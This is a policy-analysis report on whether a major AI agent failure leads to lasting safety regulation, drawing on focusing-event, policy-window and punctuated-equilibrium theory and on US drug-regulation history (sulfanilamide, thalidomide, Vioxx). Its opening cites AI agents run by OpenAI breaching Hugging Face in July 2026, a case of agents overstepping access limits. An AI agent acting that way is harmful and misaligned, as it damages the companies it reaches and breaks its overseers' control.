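# Whether a major AI agent failure leads to lasting safety reform or a brief pullback

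## How disasters change policy, and what counts as lasting reform

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. In July 2026, agents run by the AI developer OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After a failure like that, a government may write safety rules and enforce them for decades. Or it may hold a few hearings while the companies involved pause a product for some months, and then everyone carries on much as before. Both outcomes have followed disasters in older industries, and political scientists have studied the difference, on and off, for about fifty years.

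Most research on disasters and policy examines how a disaster brings a problem to legislators' attention. Fewer studies examine whether the resulting rule lasts, a gap Patashnik and Zelizer complained about in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013). The two questions need separate answers because the alarm that gets a law passed has often gone by the time somebody tries to weaken it.

### Focusing events

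Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that puts a problem on the agenda. Thomas Birkland gave the term its usual definition in *After Disaster* and applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

The definition requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare. The event must do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm must fall, or be able to fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers must also learn of the event at practically the same moment as the public. This last condition matters because an industry or regulator that hears of a hazard first has time to decide how to describe it, and outside groups lose the advantage of surprise. The condition about greater harm covers near-disasters, which writers on AI call warning shots, though they dispute whether such events change anything.

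Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events. Anyone can check the conditions within days, and an event that meets them may still lead nowhere.

When a disaster does lead to policy change, events tend to follow a certain order. First, a problem that specialists had watched for years gets wide public attention. Groups that want change cite the event as proof that existing policy has failed. Groups content with existing policy play it down, arguing that the accident was a freak, that the safeguards mostly held, or that an inquiry should report before anyone acts. Legislators then hear from both. Birkland traced this process through news coverage and congressional testimony and found that it differed quite a lot among the four hazards.

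Hurricanes do enormous damage, but few organised groups work on preventing hurricane losses, so the testimony after a storm comes largely from officials who want relief money. Earthquakes have an established community of seismologists and engineers, supported by a federal research programme since 1977. After an earthquake, they propose mitigation, meaning steps taken beforehand to reduce the damage. They can keep the issue under discussion even where the public is not worried. Birkland observes in *Lessons of Disaster* that professionals know the earthquake threat outside California well, while the public perceives it much less.

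Oil spills were the clearest case of mobilisation. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude. Congress had been arguing over an oil-spill liability law since the mid-1970s without passing one. Environmental groups knew what they wanted, television showed oiled birds and otters nightly, and oil companies could not deny the pollution. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 without a dissenting vote.

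The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, also drew huge attention. But radiation is invisible, the release was small, and nuclear power already had organised supporters and opponents. Opponents took the accident as proof that the technology was unsafe, the industry replied that the containment building had worked, and neither side changed its position much. Operator training and emergency planning did change, mainly through the existing regulator and the industry, without a major new statute.

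So the size of the harm is a poor predictor of the response. Two far better predictors are whether an organised group already had a remedy ready and whether its opponents could plausibly dispute what had happened.

### Policy windows

John Kingdon, a political scientist who spent several years interviewing officials and lobbyists in Washington, gave a more general account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem because of statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a focusing event. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and the balance of organised interests.

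A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a change can pass. Someone has to bring the three together, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often have a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. In the case of the Oil Pollution Act, liability bills had been proposed more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill, which removed the political obstacle to them.

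A policy window can close because legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, because they tried and failed and do not want to spend more effort, or because the officials who cared moved to other jobs. Sometimes it closes before anyone has a workable proposal ready. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, an American college text from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives immigration as an example of streams that do not meet. The problem gets constant attention, but the issue has become so partisan that no proposal is likely to win support from both parties.

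### The issue-attention cycle

Kingdon's account doesn't explain why public attention fades even when a problem is as bad as ever. The economist Anthony Downs had proposed an explanation in his 1972 essay on the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology". He divided the life of a public issue into five stages.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and may alarm experts or the people who suffer from it, but few others notice. In the second stage, which Downs called alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, an event makes the public aware of the problem and confident that society can solve it. Simonpoli (2023) illustrates this stage with the murder of George Floyd and the photograph of a drowned child washed ashore. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines in the fourth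 stage, as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and stop thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is entering its own second stage. In the final, post-problem stage, interest stays low but occasionally revives.

Downs thought only some issues go through this cycle. The likely ones are problems that hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not entertain the public for long. A break-in at a software company's servers has all three features for most people most of the time.

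In Downs's issue-attention cycle, public alarm fades, but the post-problem stage differs from the pre-problem stage because governments may have set up agencies and programmes while interest was high, and these usually persist. People often overlook this and cite the cycle as a theory of brief alarm alone. Guy Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea against the record of government reorganisation in the United States and found that organisational activity in a policy area peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. This fits Downs's point about institutions better than it fits the popular reading. Since attention falls either way, the practical question is what officials build before it does.

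### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why most policy barely changes for long periods and then changes in large jumps. Scholars had usually studied the stability and the jumps separately. Baumgartner and Jones first worked out the theory in 1993 through case studies of issues such as nuclear power and pesticides.

The quiet periods depend on what they call a policy monopoly, in which a small set of agencies, legislative committees and industry groups handles an issue, and a favourable public image keeps everyone else out. American nuclear power had such a monopoly after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it, and the public associated nuclear power with cheap electricity and scientific progress.

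Critics who cannot win inside a monopoly take their argument elsewhere, which Baumgartner and Jones call a venue shift. Opponents of nuclear power went to the courts, state utility regulators and other congressional committees. Each new venue brought in people who did not share the old image of nuclear power. Their criticism damaged that image further, which drew in still more venues. This positive feedback makes the eventual change fast. The nuclear monopoly was already breaking up by the time of Three Mile Island, so the accident should not get credit for everything that followed it.

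A shortage of attention underlies all this. Governments usually have information about problems but lack time to consider it, and a legislature can deal with only a few matters at once. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) explains that officials ignore most issues most of the time and the neglected ones get worse, so when one finally gets attention, the government has to make up for all the moderate adjustments it failed to make earlier. On this view, a disaster can set off a large response that is mostly due to earlier neglect.

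### The evidence from budgets

Case studies of dramatic change cannot show how common it is, so Baumgartner, Jones and others turned to government budgets, which supply thousands of comparable decisions. John Padgett had worked out in 1980 that if budgets adjusted a little each year in response to many independent pressures, as the older theory held, the yearly percentage changes would form a normal distribution, or bell curve. Punctuated equilibrium implies more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would have, and fewer in between.

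Kurtosis measures how fat a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of their average squared distance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher kurtosis means more extreme cases than a normal distribution would produce.

Ordinary kurtosis raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, so a single extreme value can dominate the result. Researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, which uses gaps between sorted values. For four values drawn at random, it takes the gap between the largest and the smallest and subtracts three times the gap between the middle two. The average of this difference over many draws is divided by four, then by half the average gap between two random values. The result is about 0.123 for a normal distribution.

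A small invented example shows both measures at work. Two towns each have ten budget lines, and the yearly changes, in percent, are these:

| | Yearly changes in ten budget lines (%) | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | −15, −10, −7, −4, −1, 1, 4, 7, 10, 15 | 8.8 | 2.07 | 0.09 |
| Town B | −20, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 9.3 | 4.34 | 0.56 |

The average change is zero in both towns. For Town B, the mean squared change is 86 and the mean fourth power is 32,070.8, so kurtosis is 32,070.8 divided by 86², or 4.34. Ten values from a true bell curve will usually give a kurtosis somewhat under 3. Town B's L-kurtosis is 2.88, the average over every possible group of four, divided by 5.11, the average over every possible pair, or 0.56. For Town A, the same averages are 0.52 and 5.62, so L-kurtosis is 0.09. The overall spread is nearly the same in the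 two towns, but Town A adjusts every line moderately, while Town B leaves eight lines almost unchanged and overhauls two.

Real governments look like Town B. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Bryan Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the pattern across Western democracies, with L-kurtosis ranging from roughly 0.3 in the United Kingdom to 0.6 in Belgium. In Brazil, Rey and colleagues found an L-kurtosis of 0.401 across 1,196 yearly changes between 1964 and 2010. The figure was 0.409 under military rule and 0.382 under democracy, and the year-by-year averages for the two periods were statistically indistinguishable. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) also found that, within each country they examined, kurtosis rises as decisions become harder to reach, which means that more of an institution's output comes in jumps.

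The measure has its critics. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, compared L-kurtosis with two rivals on 18,834 spending changes in the 55 counties of West Virginia. Switching from L-kurtosis to the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality used here to show how unevenly change is spread over time, moved the typical county only three or four places in the ranking. Switching to a measure based on fitting a t-distribution, a bell-like curve with adjustable tails, moved it 14 or 15 places. Even for L-kurtosis, they had to drop one capital-projects line that had grown by 1.4 million percent. The dispute affects which governments count as jumpier, but not the basic finding that budgets do not follow a bell curve.

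The budget evidence proves little about disasters. High kurtosis is evidence that jumps occur, but it doesn't identify their causes, and a jump that the next budget reverses counts as two jumps. Segal and Baumgartner (2024) partly addressed persistence by looking for runs of change in the same direction. Almost 65% of changes fell in series of four years or more, and the long series had the same high kurtosis as the short ones. Among the growing series, 21% accounted for 80% of the total increase. Large changes can evidently build up over years as well as happen all at once. However, this evidence covers only spending, and an agency can stop enforcing a safety rule even if the rule itself never changes.

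### Why passing a law does not make it last

Most studies of policy change stop once a reform is enacted. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows American reforms in taxation, farm subsidies, airline regulation, emissions trading and other fields after Congress passed them. Most of these reforms were meant to benefit the general public, against the wishes of some well-organised interest. Kelman (2008), who reviewed the book in *How to sustain reforms*, had a personal stake in it because he ran federal procurement policy during the 1990s reforms, one of its six cases. He reports that most of the reforms lost much of their force after enactment.

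Two of Patashnik's cases show how a reform can erode or last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, and economists of both parties admired it. But Congress kept the procedures lobbyists had used to obtain the loopholes, and within a few years it was handing out new ones. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted. Congress abolished the board that had protected established airlines from competition, so they had nowhere to apply to get that protection back. Carriers meanwhile reorganised their routes and fleets around the open market.

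Policy feedback is the way a rule, once in force, creates groups and routines that defend it or opponents that wear it down. Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish between the resources a policy hands out, the way it changes people's understanding of their interests, and the institutions that support it. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, required tankers in American waters to have double hulls, phased in up to 2015. Owners who have paid for double hulls don't want their competitors to be exempt.

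Safety rules often start at a political disadvantage because their benefits are spread across many people who will never know which accident they avoided, while their costs fall on a few firms that watch them closely. Patashnik and Zelizer write that ordinary citizens tend to lose interest just as those firms are preparing to fight the rules again. Laws passed in a crisis are also open to the argument that the emergency is over. Patashnik and Zelizer predicted that opponents would say this, once times improved, about the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation after the 2008 crash.

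A law passed by a large majority can still be repealed soon afterwards. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to extend Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to cover drugs and catastrophic illness. Opponents then spread the false claim that every pensioner would have to pay an extra $800, and Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later. Laws passed by close, partisan votes face an added risk, because the losing party has a reason to keep opposing them until it returns to power.

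Legislators also give up durability to get a bill passed. Scheffler (2024) calls these bargains "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" and traces them in the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. The law still stands, but it is much more modest than the version the president signed. In a conversation with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said the lost provisions include the penalty for not having insurance, a tax on expensive health plans, and a board meant to restrain costs.

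Patashnik cites a study of American federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. It found that in each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of being terminated and a 4 to 5% chance of being either terminated or substantially altered. The risk begins to fall after a decade. At a 4 to 5% annual rate, around a fifth of programmes would be changed or ended within five years, and between a third and two-fifths within ten. These were spending programmes, with recipients to defend them, so the rates may not hold for safety regulation. But their period of greatest risk lasted about ten years, much longer than most public alarm does.

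### The trouble with explaining things afterwards

Critics say this body of theory explains attention much better than outcomes. Birkland and Downs trace how a problem reaches the agenda, and some later writers have assumed that policy change follows, though often it does not. A related complaint is that the theory relies on hindsight. After a law passes, an analyst can always identify a window that allowed it, and if no law passes, the analyst can say that the streams never met. Baumgartner and Jones concede part of this. Writing with James True, they said of punctuated equilibrium that "it will not help us to make point-specific predictions for particular policy issues". Research on policy feedback has a similar problem. Andrea Campbell, who works in that field, pointed out that scholars had mostly picked cases where feedback occurred, which cannot show when it fails to occur.

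Birkland defines a focusing event by features of the event itself, so a researcher can list every hurricane or spill that qualifies and count the ones that changed nothing. Punctuated equilibrium theory makes a testable prediction about the statistical distribution of policy changes, and the data have matched it. Patashnik and Kent Weaver argue that the main risks to a reform's durability can often be foreseen in broad outline. A policy is likely to run into trouble if its beneficiaries are scattered and its losses are large, immediate and concentrated, and an analyst can see both features on the day it passes.

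These replies only partly answer the hindsight complaint. The theories help identify what to look for and give reasons to expect one result more than another. But they don't provide probabilities for a single case, so a forecast about AI agents can't take its probabilities from them.

### A yardstick for the cases

Comparing a poisoned medicine with a stock-market crash requires asking the same things of both. Five questions follow from the research.

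1. Was a proposal ready? A bill, draft rule or technical standard counts only if it existed before the disaster.
2. Were the victims visible? Identifiable people with undeniable injuries keep an issue alive in a way that statistical or merely possible harm does not.
3. Did an agency already have authority? An existing regulator can act within weeks, as after Three Mile Island, without waiting for a legislature. What an agency does alone, a later head of the agency can sometimes undo alone.
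4. Who gained from keeping the rule? Candidates include firms that have already paid to comply, professions whose work depends on it, and officials whose jobs consist of enforcing it.
5. What was left after one, five and ten years?

The first three questions can be answered from documents from the time of the disaster. They are best answered before the fifth, because knowing that a proposal passed can bias a reader toward judging that it was "ready." The fourth is harder to answer independently of the outcome, because beneficiaries may appear only after the rule has been in force for a while. A handful of cases is also too few to determine how much weight each condition deserves.

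The possible outcomes range from durable reform to brief retrenchment. A durable reform is a binding change that is still enforced five years later and has survived an attempt to weaken it or a change of government. A brief retrenchment is a pause or withdrawal by companies or regulators that is reversed within about a year and leaves no binding duty.

The five-year line is this report's convention, and other scholars draw it elsewhere or not at all. On Berry, Burden and Howell's figures, roughly four in five programmes would pass it unaltered, so lasting five years is a lenient test. Much of the strictness comes from the requirement that a rule survive some opposition. The ten-year check is included because the danger lasts about that long. Amendment alone does not count as failure, since it can make a programme stronger, as it did when Congress rewrote Social Security, the American state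 pension, in 1939 and 1950.

Many cases will be neither lasting reform nor a brief pullback. Symbolic reform is a law that lets legislators show concern but imposes little on anyone. It may stay in force forever because nobody has a reason to attack it. Partial reform either keeps some binding duties after others have been removed, as with the Affordable Care Act, or covers only part of the hazard from the start. In a permanent withdrawal, a company or a whole industry gives up an activity without any rule requiring it to, as when regular passenger travel by airship ended after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Withdrawal can remove a danger completely, but it puts no duty on a firm that later wants to take up the activity.

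The fifth question has no answer yet for the events of 2026. The first anniversary of the Hugging Face breach falls in July 2027 and the fifth in July 2031, so as of December 2026 it is too early to apply even the label "brief retrenchment". Early signs to check are whether any new duty is binding, whether a named agency has the money and staff to enforce it, whether companies are making investments they would not want to waste, and who has started asking for exemptions.

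## Drug disasters: sulfanilamide, thalidomide and Vioxx

In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Congress imposed the safety requirement in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. It added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after a sedative called thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. Both requirements are still law, and few rules that followed a disaster have lasted as long. But Congress was already considering a bill when each disaster happened, and the best-known provision of the 1962 law, the effectiveness requirement, did not address the safety problem that thalidomide had exposed.

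### The bill of 1933

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulteration and false labels. A deadly drug was legal as long as it matched its stated strength and its label was accurate. The FDA looked for violations among products already on sale.

In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's permission to replace the Act. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the new bill, calls the fight over it "a campaign of attrition" in his history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Makers of proprietary medicines objected to the FDA's practice of seizing a product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue, and apple growers wanted to keep selling fruit with traces of lead arsenate on it. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA out of that field. Nearly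 every member of the House had some affected business in their district.

The FDA, several national women's organisations and a few legislators supported the bill. Their leader was Royal Copeland, a senator and physician from New York, who later admitted that he had introduced the first version without reading all of it. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so its staff assembled an exhibit of harmful and worthless products, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". It included Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, whose maker had been prosecuted under the old law and acquitted.

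The press mostly ignored the bill. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, and then only to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict seizures. In 1936 a compromise on advertising failed in the House, 190 to 70. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but it stalled in the House.

### The elixir

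Sulfanilamide cured streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required anyone to. In September the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

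Reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October and the FDA three days later. The agency assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They checked sales slips one at a time, and one inspector found a bottle on a patient's grave. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could not have seized the drug if Massengill had called it a "solution". Its only legal ground was that the label "elixir" was false, because an elixir contains alcohol and this product had none.

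Cavers, writing soon after the sulfanilamide disaster, put the death toll at no fewer than 73 and perhaps more than 90, while Wax's *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives 105.

The poisonings exposed a gap in the reform bill as well as in the old law. Tugwell's drafters had deliberately kept the FDA as an enforcement agency rather than a licensing one, and Cavers still thought later that a general licensing system would have been politically impracticable. He conceded that the elixir could quite possibly have gone on sale under any of the earlier versions of the bill. So Copeland introduced a short separate bill that barred a new drug from sale until the government had found it "not unsafe". A fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938.

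Under the new section, a manufacturer had to submit its safety tests, the drug's ingredients, its production methods, samples and proposed labels. The government could refuse if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, if the manufacturing was unreliable, or if it had too little information to decide. The company could start selling if officials did nothing for 60 days, a period officials could extend to 180 days.

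### How much the deaths explain

Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) uses the 1938 Act to examine a familiar story, in which a shocking event angers the public and the public forces politicians to regulate. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, later argued in a book on the FDA that the agency and its allies in Congress drove the law and shaped how people understood the deaths, according to a former FDA employee's review in the magazine Asterisk. In this account, newspapers gave the poisonings limited coverage because most victims were black men, and sympathy grew only after an official report featured a young white girl. The report included a letter and a photograph, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, and presented the deaths as avoidable under a better law. Ballentine describes many of the victims as children with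 sore throats, which fits poorly with the claim that most were black men.

Cavers's history supports much of Carpenter's argument. He says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and the fight was over its strength. The deaths did little to help the reformers except on new drugs. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. On 1 June the House passed the main bill with a clause, written for the apple growers, that would have let any one of more than eighty district courts block a regulation nationwide. The secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 law. House and Senate negotiators softened the clause only at the end.

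In 1937 the head of the FDA pointed out that another drug, dinitrophenol, had been on sale for some years and was still causing deaths and blindness. That harm had come gradually, and Congress had not acted on it. The elixir deaths came within a few weeks and from one product, which is much closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Most plausibly, the campaign explains why there was a bill to amend, and the elixir deaths explain why Congress added premarket review to it. Hardly any of this required a public outcry. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

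### Thalidomide and the hearings on prices

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, and one of her first assignments was an application from the Merrell company to sell thalidomide. West Germans were then taking a million doses a day. Merrell regarded American approval as a formality, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. One of its executives pressed Kelsey with calls, letters and visits, but she refused to approve the application because it offered testimonials in place of clinical data. Each time she ruled it incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted.

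By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected children at more than 10,000 in 46 countries, including about 17 in the United States. The American cases show a weakness in the 1938 Act, which exempted drugs under investigation. Merrell had used the exemption freely. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported as pregnant. No law required the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten of the deformed babies were born to women who had taken these domestic tablets.

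Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating drug companies' prices and patents since 1959 through hearings of the antitrust subcommittee, which he chaired. His bill aimed mainly to make drugs cheaper through competition. It would also have required proof that drugs worked, which was related to price because patients who buy an ineffective drug are wasting their money. The bill did not have the votes to pass.

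On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* ran Morton Mintz's article on Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the market. Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the story, in what Carpenter calls "a carefully timed leak". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October, 87 days after the article. *Orphans in the Market* notes that Congress had by then removed most of the provisions on price competition.

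The amendments required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson conclude that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy. They are right about the effectiveness requirement, since thalidomide worked as a sedative and the existing safety rule had already kept it off the American market. But their conclusion is too broad, because the amendments also required companies to file a testing plan before giving a drug to people and to get the subjects' consent. Those rules directly addressed how the 20,000 Americans had received thalidomide. Congress also ended the 60-day default, so the FDA's silence no longer counted as permission.

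### How a waiting bill gets attached to a disaster

The mismatch arises because a disaster opens a policy window for perhaps a few months, while a complicated statute takes years to write. People who already have a draft bill start far ahead because a committee has held hearings, lawyers have argued over the definitions, and supporters know what they want. Legislators who need to be seen acting before the next election vote for the bill that already exists.

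The sponsors then cut the price provisions from the bill. These had the most determined opponents in 1962, and drug companies could fight them without appearing to defend thalidomide. Opposing stricter drug testing that summer was much harder. The bill's connection to thalidomide had to persuade only people who had read neither the bill nor the medical evidence, and for them it was enough that both concerned drug safety. As a result, much of the law reflected Kefauver's concerns from 1959.

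The 1938 Act took shape differently. Nobody had a premarket review section ready, but the problem was narrow, the new text was short, and it could be added to a much larger bill already in Congress. Reformers who have no answer ready when a disaster happens may still get one enacted if they can write it quickly and add it to a pending bill.

Critics sometimes describe both laws as panic. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* uses that word and blames the two statutes for locking in animal testing, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice. The complaint about animal tests has some force, but "panic" is an odd word for these laws, since Congress argued over one for five years and the other followed almost three years of hearings.

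### What the 1962 law cost

Proving effectiveness took a lot of work. Seidman quotes figures from one manufacturer, Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1962 application for a contraceptive had 12,370 pages, and its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine had about 72,000.

In 1973, the Chicago school economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure the effect of the amendments. He counted new drugs before and after them, separating new chemical entities (drugs with a single active chemical that nobody had sold before) from combinations and copies of existing drugs.

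| Average per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

New chemical entities fell from an average of 42 a year to 16, a drop of about 60%. Peltzman checked whether a slower market explained the drop by modelling the number of new drugs as a response to growth in demand for medicines. The relationship changed after 1962, and he attributed the change to the law.

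Peltzman then asked whether the law had saved people from wasting money. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped in the years after its introduction as doctors learned that it did not work. He compared demand shortly after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that it caused losses of $300–400 million a year by reducing the number of new drugs and the information about them, and another $50 million by weakening competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year. He was more tentative about safety, but he thought patients would probably do better with faster approvals and a somewhat higher risk of another thalidomide.

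Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings in 1973 largely to discredit this work. The FDA testified that innovation had begun falling before 1962. Peltzman's averages show a fall before 1962 only among combinations and copies, though a four-year average can hide a decline within the period. The agency also said that the number of "important" new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that "important" was a subjective label, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant drop. Nelson's better objection was that doctors often prescribe badly, so their purchases are weak evidence that a drug works. Demand for a useless drug could stay stable if doctors never learned that it didn't work.

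William Wardell, a pharmacologist, avoided that difficulty by comparing the United States with Britain drug by drug. He found that Britain had gained useful medicines sooner, with little additional harm from side effects. In 1974 the head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing, but still opposed repeal.

The fall in the number of new drugs is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of it the amendments caused, since thalidomide itself gave companies and doctors reason to be careful. The dollar figures depend on an assumption about doctors that many doctors would reject. An economist who worked for a later government review thought there was not enough evidence to determine the law's overall effect on consumers.

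### Why approval before sale lasted

Peltzman's conclusion supported repeal, but Congress never came close to it. Seidman suggests one reason is that people injured by a drug can testify, while those who suffer because a drug was never developed don't find out. An FDA commissioner complained in the 1970s that he could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve something. The rule therefore faced less of the political disadvantage that safety rules usually have, because the people it harmed most, patients who went without a treatment, were at least as scattered as the people it protected.

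The FDA's power to block drugs before they reach the market also helped. Most regulators deal with products already on sale, when the company has customers, revenue and time. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) traces the agency's influence to this veto. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the world's most profitable drug market, so the agency can get its way on trial design, labels and manufacturing with a fairly small staff.

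Drug companies came to have reasons to oppose repeal. They built departments around the approval process, and doctors and foreign regulators took approval as a sign that a product had passed a demanding test. The process also kept out rivals who could not afford the trials. Peltzman counted $50 million as a loss to consumers from weaker competition, but at least part of that was a gain to the established firms. Companies complained constantly about delay in the 1970s, but the opposition was divided.

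Courts supported the FDA early on. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which Jotwell singles out as a ruling that strengthened the agency, the Supreme Court held that a company's president could be guilty of shipping misbranded drugs even without knowing about it. Thirty years later, the Court upheld the FDA's power to withdraw older drugs whose makers had no well-controlled studies. Doctors came to treat the controlled trial as the normal way to find out whether a medicine works. By the 1980s, repeal would have meant dismantling much ordinary medical research. This is an unusually strong case of policy feedback, and it took decades to develop.

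### User fees and faster approval

Patients were the first opponents with real moral weight. In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer could say that delay was killing them, and reporters could photograph them. The FDA opened more ways to get experimental drugs, and in 1992 it adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but requires it to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

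Also in 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their applications if it committed to faster reviews. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter traces flaws in the review system to this law. A study he led argued that the rush to meet deadlines led to more safety problems after drugs reached the market. FDA staff disagreed. The Asterisk reviewer, who worked at the agency, credits the fees with more than doubling its headcount between 2008 and 2019 and making it the fastest drug regulator in the world. Both could be true. The fees paid for a better agency but also made it depend on money from the companies it regulates.

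Direct attacks on the FDA's authority were less successful. In the 1990s, members of Congress introduced bills that Carpenter, quoted in *Drug Kingpin* in Issues in Science and Technology, considered close to "evisceration". Those bills failed, and Congress passed a milder law in 1997, but Carpenter dates the decline of the agency's power from that law.

### Vioxx and the 2007 law

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A study published in 2000 had already pointed to a heart risk. The FDA could refuse to approve a new drug, but once a drug was on sale, the agency had to negotiate most label changes with the manufacturer, and Vioxx's label did not carry a warning about heart risk until April 2002. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job on drug safety and effectiveness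 fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

Congress responded in September 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The act let the FDA order safety studies after approval, order new warnings, and require special precautions for risky drugs, with fines for companies that failed to comply. The regulator already existed, and the industry already accepted it. The safety provisions passed in the same bill that renewed the FDA's expiring authority to collect user fees, which both the agency and the companies needed. A law that needs periodic renewal gives reformers and their opponents a chance to change it on a known date, even three years after the scandal.

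### The yardstick applied

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments | 2007 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a proposal ready? | A bill was, but without premarket review | Yes, though mainly to lower prices | Yes, with a fee renewal to carry it |
| Were the victims visible? | Yes, once an official report publicised them | Very, though mostly abroad | Hardly; heart attacks have many causes |
| Did an agency have authority? | Only over adulteration and false labels | Yes, over safety before sale | Yes, but weak after approval |
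| Who gained from keeping the rule? | The FDA and, later, established firms | The same, plus researchers who run trials | Mainly the FDA |
| What was left after one, five and ten years? | All of the premarket rule | All of the main requirements | The main powers |

All three count as durable reforms. Each was still in force five years later and outlasted a change of party in the White House, though for the 1938 Act that change didn't come until 1953. The 2007 law is the least impressive because it filled a gap in a system that already worked. It is also the only one that passed without easily identifiable victims, which suggests that an established agency and a bill that has to pass can make up for weak public pressure.

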